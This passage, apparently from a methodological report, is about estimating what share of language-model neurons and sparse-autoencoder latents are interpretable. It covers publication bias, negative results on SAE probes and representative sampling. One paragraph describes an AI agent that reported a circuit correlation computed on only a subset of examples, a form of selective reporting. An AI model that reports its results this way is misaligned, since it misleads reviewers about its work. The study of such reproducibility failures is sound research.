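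Goodfire's tools at first reported that this neuron also had unrelated functions. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that "boat" was about to appear, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that similar oversights explain almost all the apparently unrelated functions his team has examined in depth. He may be right, but re-examining only the neurons that failed can only raise the share of neurons counted as interpretable. A fair audit would examine a sample of the neurons that passed just as closely, since some may have unrelated functions that the tools missed.

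### Strong activations, or all of them

Most of the censuses concentrate on strong activations, where units look easiest to interpret. Paulo and Belrose instead drew trials from the whole range of activations, which lowered their overall figure.

Researchers also define "strong" activations in different ways. Some keep a fixed percentage of a neuron's activations, such as the top 3%, and others keep everything above a fixed fraction of its maximum. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10 and its top 3% starts at 2. The percentage rule keeps everything above 2, including many activations that a person would consider weak. A cut-off at 60% of the maximum, which Jedryszek and Crook used, keeps only those above 6. Cammarata discusses both conventions and doubts that one standard suits every neuron.

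A good argument for ignoring weak activations is that Tigges and colleagues removed most of them with little average effect on the model's predictions. But they left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

### Which units are in the denominator

Some units never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was silent across 10 million tokens, and found that 2% of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. If $s$ is the share of live units that pass and $d$ is the share that are dead, then the share of all units that pass is

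$$s_{\text{all}} = (1-d)\,s$$

If 60% of the live latents pass in each of the three dictionaries, the share of all latents that pass is 59%, 39% and 21%. A reader who saw only those figures could easily conclude that larger dictionaries produce worse latents. Neurons can be dead too. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some layers of OPT-66B, an older model from Meta, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text.

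Dropping dead units is reasonable, since there is nothing to interpret, but researchers need to state how many they dropped. Other filters change what the study measures. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 377 people on latents from six image models. For each of 559 images, they removed any latent that was active on more than 10% of image patches, then took the three remaining latents that mattered most to the model's classification. This is a good way to study the latents behind typical decisions, but it doesn't estimate how interpretable the dictionary is as a whole, because participants never saw most of its latents.

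The denominator may be cases rather than units. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, counting each neuron on each occasion as a case. This could mean that 1% of neurons do this constantly, or that every neuron does it 1% of the time. For someone who wants to label neurons, the second possibility is much better than it sounds, and the first would at least confine the problem to a few neurons.

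### Raters and distractors

A weak rater makes units look less interpretable. On the 56 SmolLM2 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time, while the language model Llama 3.1 8B found it 27% of the time, not far above guessing. Results can also vary widely for a single rater. Jedryszek and Crook tested Claude on 20 latents known to detect particular amino acids. It was right 17% of the time when its answer was limited to 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when it had 512 tokens, which gave it space to reason. A census with the shorter limit would have counted few of the model's latents as interpretable.

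People's sense of understanding is also a poor guide. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants looked at example images for a latent and then clicked where they expected it to fire on a new image. Guessing would score 50. DINOv2 had the lowest median score, 71, compared with 86 for the best model. Yet people were more confident when describing DINOv2's latents in words than they were with any other model's, so a census that asked people whether a unit made sense to them could have ranked DINOv2 first.

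Easy distractors make units look more interpretable. The description "sport" would separate a tennis neuron's passages from random text, but not from passages about football. The Boltz-1 study has direct evidence of this effect. In 150 trials, the intruder happened to have the same most common highlighted amino acid as the genuine examples. Claude found the intruder in 15% of those trials, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same latents.

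Highlighting can also reveal which example is the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook calculated that if they had highlighted random positions in the intruders, a rule that ignored the amino acids would have identified them 80% of the time. They copied realistic highlighting onto the intruders instead, which reduced the rule's success rate to 20%. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in their intruders, so their raters may have had a similar cue if the genuine passages were centred on the activation.

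Colin and colleagues tested an older method, in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which contain little information about the unit. Scores should have dropped to chance (50%), but people scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another. The published results had ranked the first model as more interpretable, but the ranking reverses when scores are measured from these baselines.

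### Older and newer models

The table rises from 1.7% in a model from 2019 to about 90% in a recent one, but the describing models, the definitions and the treatment of weak activations all changed over the same period, so the rise isn't clear evidence of progress. Scoring Qwen3-32B with the 2023 method and GPT-2 XL with Goodfire's current tools would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

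Cammarata made a more controlled comparison with an image model. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He later retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. This is good evidence that design affects interpretability, but the size of the effect is unclear because he thinks weak tools were part of the reason the original neurons looked uninterpretable.

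*Sparse Transformer* points the same way for language models, and it conflicts with an earlier finding. Bricken and colleagues had tried to get clean neurons by forcing most of them to stay silent, and gave up. They explained the failure with a toy model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three options the rest of the time. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two. The average losses are

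$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The mixed neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it. But in *Sparse Transformer*, all 20 randomly chosen neurons responded to a specific concept, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The toy argument may matter less when several neurons fire together, because their combination can distinguish A from B.

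Colin and colleagues tested four large general-purpose image models. All four were less interpretable than an older kind of model of the same size that was trained only to classify labelled images. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how interpretable it was.

### The same units at 90% and at 35%

Different definitions of "interpretable" alone can produce most of the range in the table. For example, two rules could be applied to the same 100 live neurons. Under the lenient rule, only strong activations count, related ideas count as one concept, and a neuron that detects a fixed phrase can qualify. Under the strict rule, all activations count, related ideas count as separate concepts, and a neuron must detect a meaning beyond wording. The numbers in this example are invented, but each type of neuron resembles a real one described above.

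| What the neuron fires on | Neurons | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, at every strength | 35 | Pass | Pass |
| One idea when strong, unrelated things when weak | 25 | Pass | Fail |
| Several related ideas | 20 | Pass | Fail |
| One fixed phrase | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| No pattern that anyone can find | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| **Total passing** | | **90** | **35** |

Two teams could agree about every one of these neurons and still report that 90% and 35% of them are interpretable, because the teams use different rules for what counts. Each change to the lenient rule has a moderate effect by itself. Counting weak activations lowers the share to 65%, separating related ideas lowers it to 70%, and rejecting fixed phrases lowers it to 80%.

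If the 100 neurons were instead the live latents in a dictionary where 65% of latents are dead, the dictionary would have about 286 latents, and the two shares would fall to 31% and 12%.

The lenient rule is better for judging whether a network is organized arbitrarily, because related ideas and fixed phrases are not arbitrary groupings. Using a neuron to detect one particular concept requires something closer to the strict rule, since every unrelated weak activation could be a false positive.

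### Random draws and showcase examples

Templeton and colleagues opened their paper with four hand-picked latents. If they had instead drawn four at random from a dictionary where 17.2% of latents pass, as in the ordinary SAE that Wang and colleagues tested, all four would pass about once in 1,100 such draws. In a dictionary where 90% pass, all four would pass about two times in three. Four good examples drawn at random are therefore strong evidence that most of a dictionary's latents pass, but four hand-picked examples are almost no evidence of this.

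The showcase latents, such as those for errors in code or sarcasm, are about ideas, which may lead readers to overestimate how common such latents are. In the ordinary dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, only about one in six latents was about an idea, though at that rate the dictionary would still have more than 11,000 of them. The one-in-six rate can't be transferred to Claude 3 Sonnet, which is a different model with a different SAE, but it is the best available guide to how unusual such latents may be.

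Random samples support the optimists on several points. Latents were more interpretable than neurons in the random comparisons by Templeton and colleagues, so the advantage they claimed for SAEs did not depend on choosing good examples. In the SmolLM2 sample, only one latent in seven scored below 30% on the intruder test, so people found few of them close to meaningless. The sample of 20 neurons from the sparse model is small, but it rules out a true share of interpretable neurons much below 84%, by the researchers' own standard. Goodfire's results would be the most important if outsiders confirmed them, because they concern the neurons of large, ordinary models instead of a specially designed one.

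Even a high share of interpretable units needs to be compared with a control. Heap and colleagues got similar auto-interpretation scores from trained and random transformers, and Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 even in SAEs with a frozen random encoder. If 30% of a random sample of latents from a normal SAE also scored above 0.7, that would not be evidence that training the encoder had helped.

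## Do published results overstate what researchers usually find?

Published results probably overstate what interpretability researchers usually find, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. A census estimates the share of clean units in one model, but most readers form their impression of the field from the papers that researchers chose to write. Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of every study that researchers ran, including the unsuccessful ones, and few fields keep such a list.

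### A complete list of studies

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 using the records of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for academics on representative samples of Americans. TESS has proposals peer reviewed, rejects most of them, and requires samples large enough to detect a real effect, so a null result was unlikely to come from a badly designed study. The team emailed the researchers when they could find no sign of a paper.

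Researchers had published about 60% of the experiments with strong results, 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Most of this gap arose because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and they were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong ones. Among written-up studies, publication rates did not differ significantly by result, at about 57% for null results (20/35) and 63% for strong ones (60/95).

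Franco and colleagues also received detailed replies from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen gave up because they thought nobody would publish a null result, even one they themselves found interesting, and nine moved on to other work. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

These rates can't be applied to AI research. An interpretability researcher can start a project in an afternoon and drop it the next day, which probably leaves more failures unreported. But the researcher can also post a negative result on a forum without going through a journal. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, accept that the problem is serious but say that its extent varies between disciplines. They cite a warning from Fanelli, who studies bias in science, that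 many fields have little evidence either way about publication bias.

Some evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations. The review found that 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, where the standard method was not at its best. The reviewers concluded that researchers rarely publish when machine learning performs worse.

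### From write-up rates to reported shares

Suppose researchers examine 1,000 units, 35% of them clean, and write up each clean unit with probability 0.8 and each other unit with probability 0.1. On average, they will report 280 of the 350 clean units and 65 of the other 650, so 81% of the reported units (280 of 345) will be clean.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If $p$ is the true share of clean units and clean units are $k$ times as likely to appear in print, the reported share $p'$ satisfies

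$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the reported share for several ratios. A ratio of 3 matches the publication rates for strong and null results in TESS, and a ratio of 8 matches the example.

| True share of clean units | Reported share, $k=1$ | Reported share, $k=3$ | Reported share, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 35% | 35% | 62% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

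Publication bias therefore makes little difference if Goodfire's estimate of about 90% is right, but a large difference if clean units are rare. Readers can't infer the true share from the published share alone, because a published share of 81% could come from a true share of 35% with a ratio of 8, or a true share of 59% with a ratio of 3.

Even if every project is published, researchers can also cause this bias by choosing which results to report from each study. *Publication bias in situ* uses its title phrase for this choice. If a paper shows only clean latents, the reported share of clean latents is 100%, whatever the true share is.

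### How statisticians look for missing studies

Most methods meant to detect missing studies from the published ones test for signs of selection for statistical significance. To reach p < 0.05, an estimate usually has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. A large study with a standard error of 0.1 therefore needs an estimate of about 0.2, while a small study with a standard error of 0.4 needs about 0.8.

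A funnel plot shows each study's effect size against its standard error. Without bias, the large studies cluster around the average and the small ones spread out evenly on both sides, like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one bottom corner is empty. Egger's regression tests for this by fitting

$$\frac{y_i}{s_i} = a + \frac{b}{s_i}$$

where $y_i$ is a study's effect and $s_i$ its standard error. The intercept $a$ should be near zero if small and large studies find similar effects.

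*A Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Based Stereotype Threat* shows why finding unpublished studies also helps. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations in published studies and −0.03 in unpublished ones. With both included, the funnel plot looked symmetrical and Egger's regression showed no sign that more studies were missing.

A p-curve shows how p-values are distributed among significant results only. If there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly, so 20% of those below 0.05 will also be below 0.01. If there is a real effect that each study has an 80% chance of detecting, about 74% will be. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one was significant. The method requires an exact p-value for the main test in each study.

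Selection models estimate the filter itself. If $f(x)$ is the distribution of all results and $w(x)$ is the relative chance of publishing a result $x$, then the published results follow

$$f_{\text{pub}}(x) = \frac{w(x)\,f(x)}{\int w(u)\,f(u)\,du}$$

The calculation about clean units is a simple case, with two possible results and known values of $w$. In practice, statisticians have to estimate $w$ and $f$ together, so the answer depends on the shape they assume for $f$. Sometimes the filter is obvious without a model. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* describes a plot of more than a million z-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) from the medical database Medline. The plot has a large gap between −2 and 2, where the nonsignificant results should be.

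Another test checks whether a set of experiments succeeded too often. If five experiments each had a 50% chance of a significant result, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* warns that this test often fails to detect bias when the only thing researchers did wrong was leave out failed studies. The published effects are then too large, which makes the experiments look more likely to succeed than they were.

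### Why these methods suit interpretability badly

| Method | Data it needs | Difficulty with interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot | Comparable effect sizes with standard errors | Papers use different scores, corpora and models, often without standard errors |
| p-curve | An exact p-value for each main hypothesis | Many case studies don't test a stated hypothesis |
| Selection model | The same data, and an assumed distribution of all results | Nobody knows what the distribution looked like before selection |
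| Excess-success test | Several similar experiments with estimates of their power | Researchers seldom repeat the same experiment |
| Reporting calculation | The number of units examined | Papers often leave it out |

Better reporting would fix some of these problems, but funnel plots and p-curves would still miss selection among accurately measured results. Suppose the latents in a dictionary have true precisions ranging from 20% to 100%, and a researcher measures each one on 10,000 activations. The standard error is at most half a percentage point, so if the researcher publishes only latents with a precision above 90%, luck has almost no effect on which ones pass. A funnel plot of the published latents wouldn't reveal the omission. The standard error of a percentage shrinks as the percentage approaches 100, so the highest scores would have the smallest standard errors, which is the opposite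 of the pattern that publication bias produces. A p-curve would correctly show very strong evidence that the published latents track their concepts, but neither method would show how many others the researcher left out.

The methods are more promising for comparisons between techniques. Several teams have tested whether SAEs beat simpler techniques at the same task, and these tests can produce comparable scores with standard errors. A meta-analysis of them could assess how useful SAEs are, but not how many of their latents are clean.

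### What an audit could measure

No published meta-analysis or audit appears to have measured publication bias in interpretability. Lin and Liu (2026) come closest in *Position*, where they checked whether papers that use causal language state the assumptions behind it. They chose ten well-known papers, including ones by Bricken, Templeton, Huang and their colleagues. None had a section on these assumptions, and seven had no test of whether the conclusions would hold if an assumption failed. Eight at least partly conflated a good score on some measure with support for a causal claim.

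Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found none with a section on assumptions. But the coders saw only the abstracts and basic publication details, so they could easily have missed such a section. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say their hand-picked sample can't show how common the problem is, and they did not record how papers chose their examples.

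*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to rerun the code of 30 interpretability projects, ten written by humans and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, but one failed item in any of three runs was enough to count, and many failures were software errors such as missing packages. In one case closer to selective reporting, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit using only a subset of the examples, and the rerun gave 0.72. Because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, the 90% figure does not estimate the failure rate of published papers.

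Auditors could check for publication bias by drawing 100 interpretability papers at random and recording how each paper's examples were chosen (at random, by score, by hand or not stated), whether it reports how many were examined, and whether it shows failures. If 30% of the papers reported the number examined, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Lin and Liu's coders disagreed with one another, which is a reason to ask factual questions that leave little room for judgement.

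Researchers have also checked published papers on other topics. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined 101 machine-learning papers that used one emotion-recognition dataset. Only eight had working links to code or models, and in a group of 21 papers, only four mentioned earlier results better than their own. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers, mainly on medical images, which found inconsistent performance figures in about 30% of them.

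An auditor who only codes published papers will miss projects that never became papers, and would need something like the TESS records to find them. Grant-makers and training programmes know which projects they supported, so an auditor could record each project's aims at the start and ask two years later what happened. With about 23 successful and 23 unsuccessful projects, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in publication rates as large as the one in TESS (60% versus 20%).

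Auditors could also compare the first report of a success with later tests on more data. If first reports are typical, later results should be better about as often as they are worse. One such comparison already exists for SAEs.

### The negative results on SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on SAE latents and on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. This avoided the circularity of picking the best SAE probe by its test score.

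Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement, whether training examples were plentiful, scarce or mostly of one type. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance), but scored 0.64 on French translations.

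Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than the alternatives on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues could not replicate this across many datasets, where SAE probes won only 2.2% of the time. When they combined information from all the tokens in a text, as the Anthropic team had, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they gave the competing probes a good way to do the same. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the lead researchers write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they built a strong baseline. A team that stopped before building that baseline would have had a more positive paper without hiding anything.

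Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar findings in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. An ordinary probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 even on unfamiliar data with new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single SAE latent were much worse. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of other groups' negative results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the team's leader, described a wider move away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods shown to work on practical tasks.

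SAEs helped in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Smith and colleagues learned from the latents that only the harmless requests contained questions, a clue any probe could have exploited. They fixed the data before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too.

These results don't show that clean latents are rare. A commenter on the forum post argued that even a perfect SAE might underperform at probing, because the model may not represent a dataset's concept as a single feature. Someone replied, accepting that the results matter little to people who use SAEs only to discover unknown features.

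The two studies show that negative results can reach readers, and Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs at a leading machine-learning conference. But they wrote that there were surprisingly few other negative results, and they knew of only two studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks. A year later, Korznikov and colleagues described a growing number of negative results. Smith and colleagues released their results as informal notes because they didn't think the work suited a paper. An earlier Google DeepMind update also included replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. An audit limited to formal papers would miss both releases and so overestimate how many results go unreported.

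The failure of a popular method is also more newsworthy than most failures. A finding that SAEs lose to a simple probe on 113 datasets is much more publishable than a month-long search for a sarcasm latent that finds nothing. Published failures of SAEs on large benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that researchers also report failed searches for individual latents. Now that scepticism about SAEs attracts attention, critical results might even be easier to publish than modest positive ones.

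### Preregistration and registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's hypotheses and methods before the study begins and promises to publish the results whatever they are. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, since researchers might choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

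Researchers often depart from their plans. *Null and Noteworthy*, a neuroscience newsletter from The Transmitter, describes an analysis of 385 preregistered studies of the brain's electrical activity. Only 92 had so far led to published papers, and 15 of those followed their plans completely. On average, the papers matched 60% of the registered details. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, attributes this mostly to lack of time and doesn't suspect fraud. The registrations are still useful, because anyone can see that the other 293 studies exist and ask what happened to them.

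Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers can't preregister a discovery about a latent they haven't seen. Once they find a promising latent, however, they can fix its description, the test texts and the pass mark in advance, then run the test once. Mahale's preregistered study of circuits shows that this kind of planning is practical. It would keep researchers from adjusting the test after seeing the results, but it would not show how many other latents they had examined.

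The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry combined with a venue for negative results. Its author ends up doubtful because reviewing would take up experts' time, some work is private, and a failed project is little evidence if the people running it weren't competent. The author prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up failures.

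*Preventing the ends from justifying the means* proposes hiding a study's results from peer reviewers. In TESS, most null results never reached a reviewer, so this would do little directly. It might still help if researchers stopped expecting reviewers to reject null results.

### Counts of attempts and a place for failures

Researchers could more easily state in every paper how many units, prompts or concepts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues gave a success rate for their attribution graphs, which serves the same purpose. With a count, readers don't have to guess the ratio in the reporting calculation, but the count depends on what researchers consider an attempt. Someone who scrolls past 500 latents and studies 12 might honestly report 12, so it would be better if the software logged every latent they opened.

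In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose an online platform where researchers could post negative results, replications and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Over time, the community would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines. Under one of their draft guidelines, researchers should test on random or complete data and report the negative cases, to avoid the cherry-picking that critics alleged in early work on circuits.

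Their main example is a dispute about how small networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes addition on a clock face. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations. A third found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. This is good evidence that peer review doesn't settle such questions. It is weaker evidence for the platform, because an ordinary paper resolved the dispute, which wasn't caused by a missing negative result.

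The platform has no users yet, and it would face the same obstacle as TESS, where researchers lost interest in results they didn't expect to help their careers. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles will give people credit for replications and failed attempts. Researchers already post some work of this kind on forums, including Google DeepMind's notes, but those came from a well-known team whose failures people wanted to read about.

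### Cherry-picking that an auditor can't see

Even full access to a researcher's code may not reveal selection. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of what would have changed an automated decision. A bank might tell a woman whose loan application was rejected that a higher income and two more years of work would have got her the loan. If the model would also have accepted her had she been a man, the bank could hide its discrimination by giving only the first explanation.

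Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. One such criterion is changing as few facts as possible. In one test, a provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and the stated criterion found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Among the first 100, eight explanations ranked below an available alternative. At that rate, a random audit of ten cases would miss the problem about 43% of the time.

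Cherry-picking is harder to detect when the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the explanation program with many seeds, with and without the hidden restriction. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted version changed fewer facts on average, so it looked better by the usual standard. The effect of the restriction was often smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Even an auditor who reproduces a result exactly can't tell how many other runs the provider left out. The paper therefore recommends fixing seeds and criteria in advance over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

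Readers of a paper about latents can rerun the code and confirm that the latents in the paper behave as described, but they can't find out whether the researchers looked at 20 latents or 20,000. If the SAE is public, though, readers can draw their own random sample of its latents and estimate the share that are clean, without knowing how the researchers chose theirs.

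## How could a representative sample of a model's internals be drawn?

Anyone who samples latents from a public SAE has to decide which latents to include, how many to draw and how much weight to give each one. Neuroscientists made similar decisions when they surveyed the mouse visual cortex, and their results differed greatly from those of earlier, selective studies.

### The Allen Brain Observatory

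In the 1950s and 60s, neuroscientists studied vision by moving a single electrode through the brain until they found a neuron that responded reliably to an image. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for discoveries they made this way in cats and monkeys. In the textbook account that grew out of their work, each neuron detects a particular feature in a particular part of the scene. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues point out in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (2023) that much of the early research used stimuli that scientists had tuned by hand for individual neurons, usually in one brain area at a time.

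The Allen Institute in Seattle designed its survey to avoid this. Its researchers used the same equipment, procedures and set of gratings, photographs and film clips throughout. They had no specific hypothesis to confirm, and they released the data before publishing their own analyses. They recorded over 63,000 neurons in six areas of the visual cortex using two-photon imaging, which detects activity through a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium.

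The first large analysis covered nearly 60,000 of these neurons. Fewer than 10% fitted the textbook account, according to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, a republished press release from the institute. About two thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than the account predicts. The rest, about 30% of the total, did not respond reliably to anything the mice saw. Saskia de Vries, who led the analysis, said the earlier studies were not a big mistake, but the cells they described turned out to be a very small fraction of the cortex. Cats and monkeys have sharper central vision than mice, so their share of textbook neurons may be higher.

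### Biases that standardisation left in place

Using the same instrument on every animal doesn't remove the instrument's biases. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared 41,578 neurons from the imaging survey with 11,030 that the institute had recorded with electrodes in mice shown the same stimuli. Both methods gave similar results for neurons' preferred stimuli, but the electrodes found a larger share of responsive neurons, and imaging made neurons look more selective.

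Imaging exaggerates rapid bursts of spikes relative to isolated ones. Electrodes miss quiet neurons, as Olshausen had argued, or merge them with their neighbours. Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode recordings into the signals that imaging would have produced, which closed part of the gap between the two methods' shares of responsive neurons. The shares matched only after they also dropped electrode recordings with few events or too much contamination from other cells.

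The survey was not a random sample of the cortex either. Imaging shows only neurons that carry the fluorescent protein, and the institute's choice of genetically modified mice over-represented neurons from layer 4. The figure of under 10% is therefore a share of the recorded neurons. To estimate the share in the whole cortex, researchers would have to give more weight to the kinds of neuron the survey under-represents.

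Interpretability researchers have an easier job in this respect, because software can read every neuron in a model exactly, including the quiet ones.

### The claim and the sampling frame

Researchers should write down their claim before they draw a sample, because every later choice depends on it. For example, they might claim that at least 60% of the live latents in an SAE have precision and recall of at least 80% for their written descriptions, and that switching them off has the effect the description predicts. The thresholds are judgement calls, but writing them down lets anyone check whether the researchers changed them later.

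The sampling frame, the list of units that could be drawn, depends on the claim. The model's design determines the list of neurons, but researchers still have to decide whether to count a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, as Cammarata does. A list of neurons also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. For latents, researchers have to specify the exact sparse autoencoder (SAE), the layer and the rule for calling a latent live.

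Published studies often sample from a narrower pool than their summaries suggest. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 latents uniformly at random, but only from those that pass filters for activation strength and number of contexts, so the sample is representative of the filtered pool and not of the whole dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards latents with no activations left once the strongest are set aside, and replaces them with spare candidates so that it can still score 100 per group. This is reasonable for comparing groups of latents, but it leaves the discarded latents out of the denominator.

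Inactive latents can drop out of the denominator in the same way. To get about 250 active latents, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 from their SAE for Pythia-160M and 2,000 from their SAE for Apertus-8B. If 60% of the active latents passed some test, they would make up 50% of all the latents drawn for Pythia but only 7.5% for Apertus. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting every latent they drew.

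### Strata and random draws

Suppose an SAE has 100,000 live latents, of which 90,000 fire rarely and 10,000 fire often. Suppose also that 30% of the rare latents are clean, compared with 80% of the frequent ones. These numbers are invented, and in a real dictionary the rare latents could be clean more often than the frequent ones.

A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 frequent latents, too few to say much about them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the frame into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. Latents can sensibly be grouped by firing frequency and layer. Frequencies range over several powers of ten, so the frequency groups should cover that range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports some properties of latents in frequency groups of this kind.

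Within each group, a program should draw the sample using a random seed that the researchers publish in advance. Otherwise they could secretly redraw until the sample looked good.

Suppose the researchers draw 200 rare and 200 frequent latents, and find that 60 of the rare ones and 160 of the frequent ones are clean. That makes 220 out of 400, or 55%, but this figure depends on the decision to draw equal numbers. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for it by dividing each result by the unit's chance of selection:

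$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the frame, $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is clean and 0 if it isn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the draw would include unit $i$. Each rare latent had a chance of 200 in 90,000, so it stands for 450 latents. Each frequent one had a chance of 200 in 10,000 and stands for 50. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{60 \times 450 + 160 \times 50}{100{,}000} = \frac{27{,}000 + 8{,}000}{100{,}000} = 35\%$$

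The estimator is right on average because a clean unit contributes $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which averages to 1. This works only if researchers know every $\pi_i$ and no $\pi_i$ is zero. Weighting can't correct for latents that someone noticed while browsing, because their chance of selection is unknown, or for latents that a filter removed, because their chance was zero.

### Weighting by count or by activations

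The 35% treats every latent equally. Suppose the 10,000 frequent latents account for four fifths of all activations, which means that each fires 36 times as often as a rare one. Weighted by activations, the clean share is

$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 80\% = 70\%$$

Both figures correctly describe the same dictionary. A latent picked at random from the dictionary has a 35% chance of being clean, which matters to someone who wants to label all the latents or search them for a particular concept. The chance rises to 70% if the latent is picked from those firing on ordinary text, and this is the relevant figure for someone who wants to read what the model is representing at a given moment. A paper that reports only one figure could mislead readers who need the other. Researchers could also weight latents by how much switching them off changes the model's output, which would be better for judging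 how much of the model's behaviour the clean latents explain.

The best way to divide the sample among groups of latents depends on the weighting. The table shows the estimates and their 95% margins of error for three ways to divide 400 draws, assuming that latents within each group fire equally often.

| Rare latents drawn | Frequent latents drawn | Share by count | Share by activations |
|---|---|---|---|
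| 360 | 40 | 35% ± 4.4 points | 70% ± 10.0 points |
| 200 | 200 | 35% ± 5.7 points | 70% ± 4.6 points |
| 100 | 300 | 35% ± 8.1 points | 70% ± 4.0 points |

Drawing equal numbers is a good compromise if researchers want to report both shares.

### Inputs for each unit

Each latent in the sample needs its own sample of text. To measure precision, researchers should draw passages from the whole range of activations, as some already do. *DECODE* (2026), for example, divides each latent's activating examples into four levels of strength and takes five from each level.

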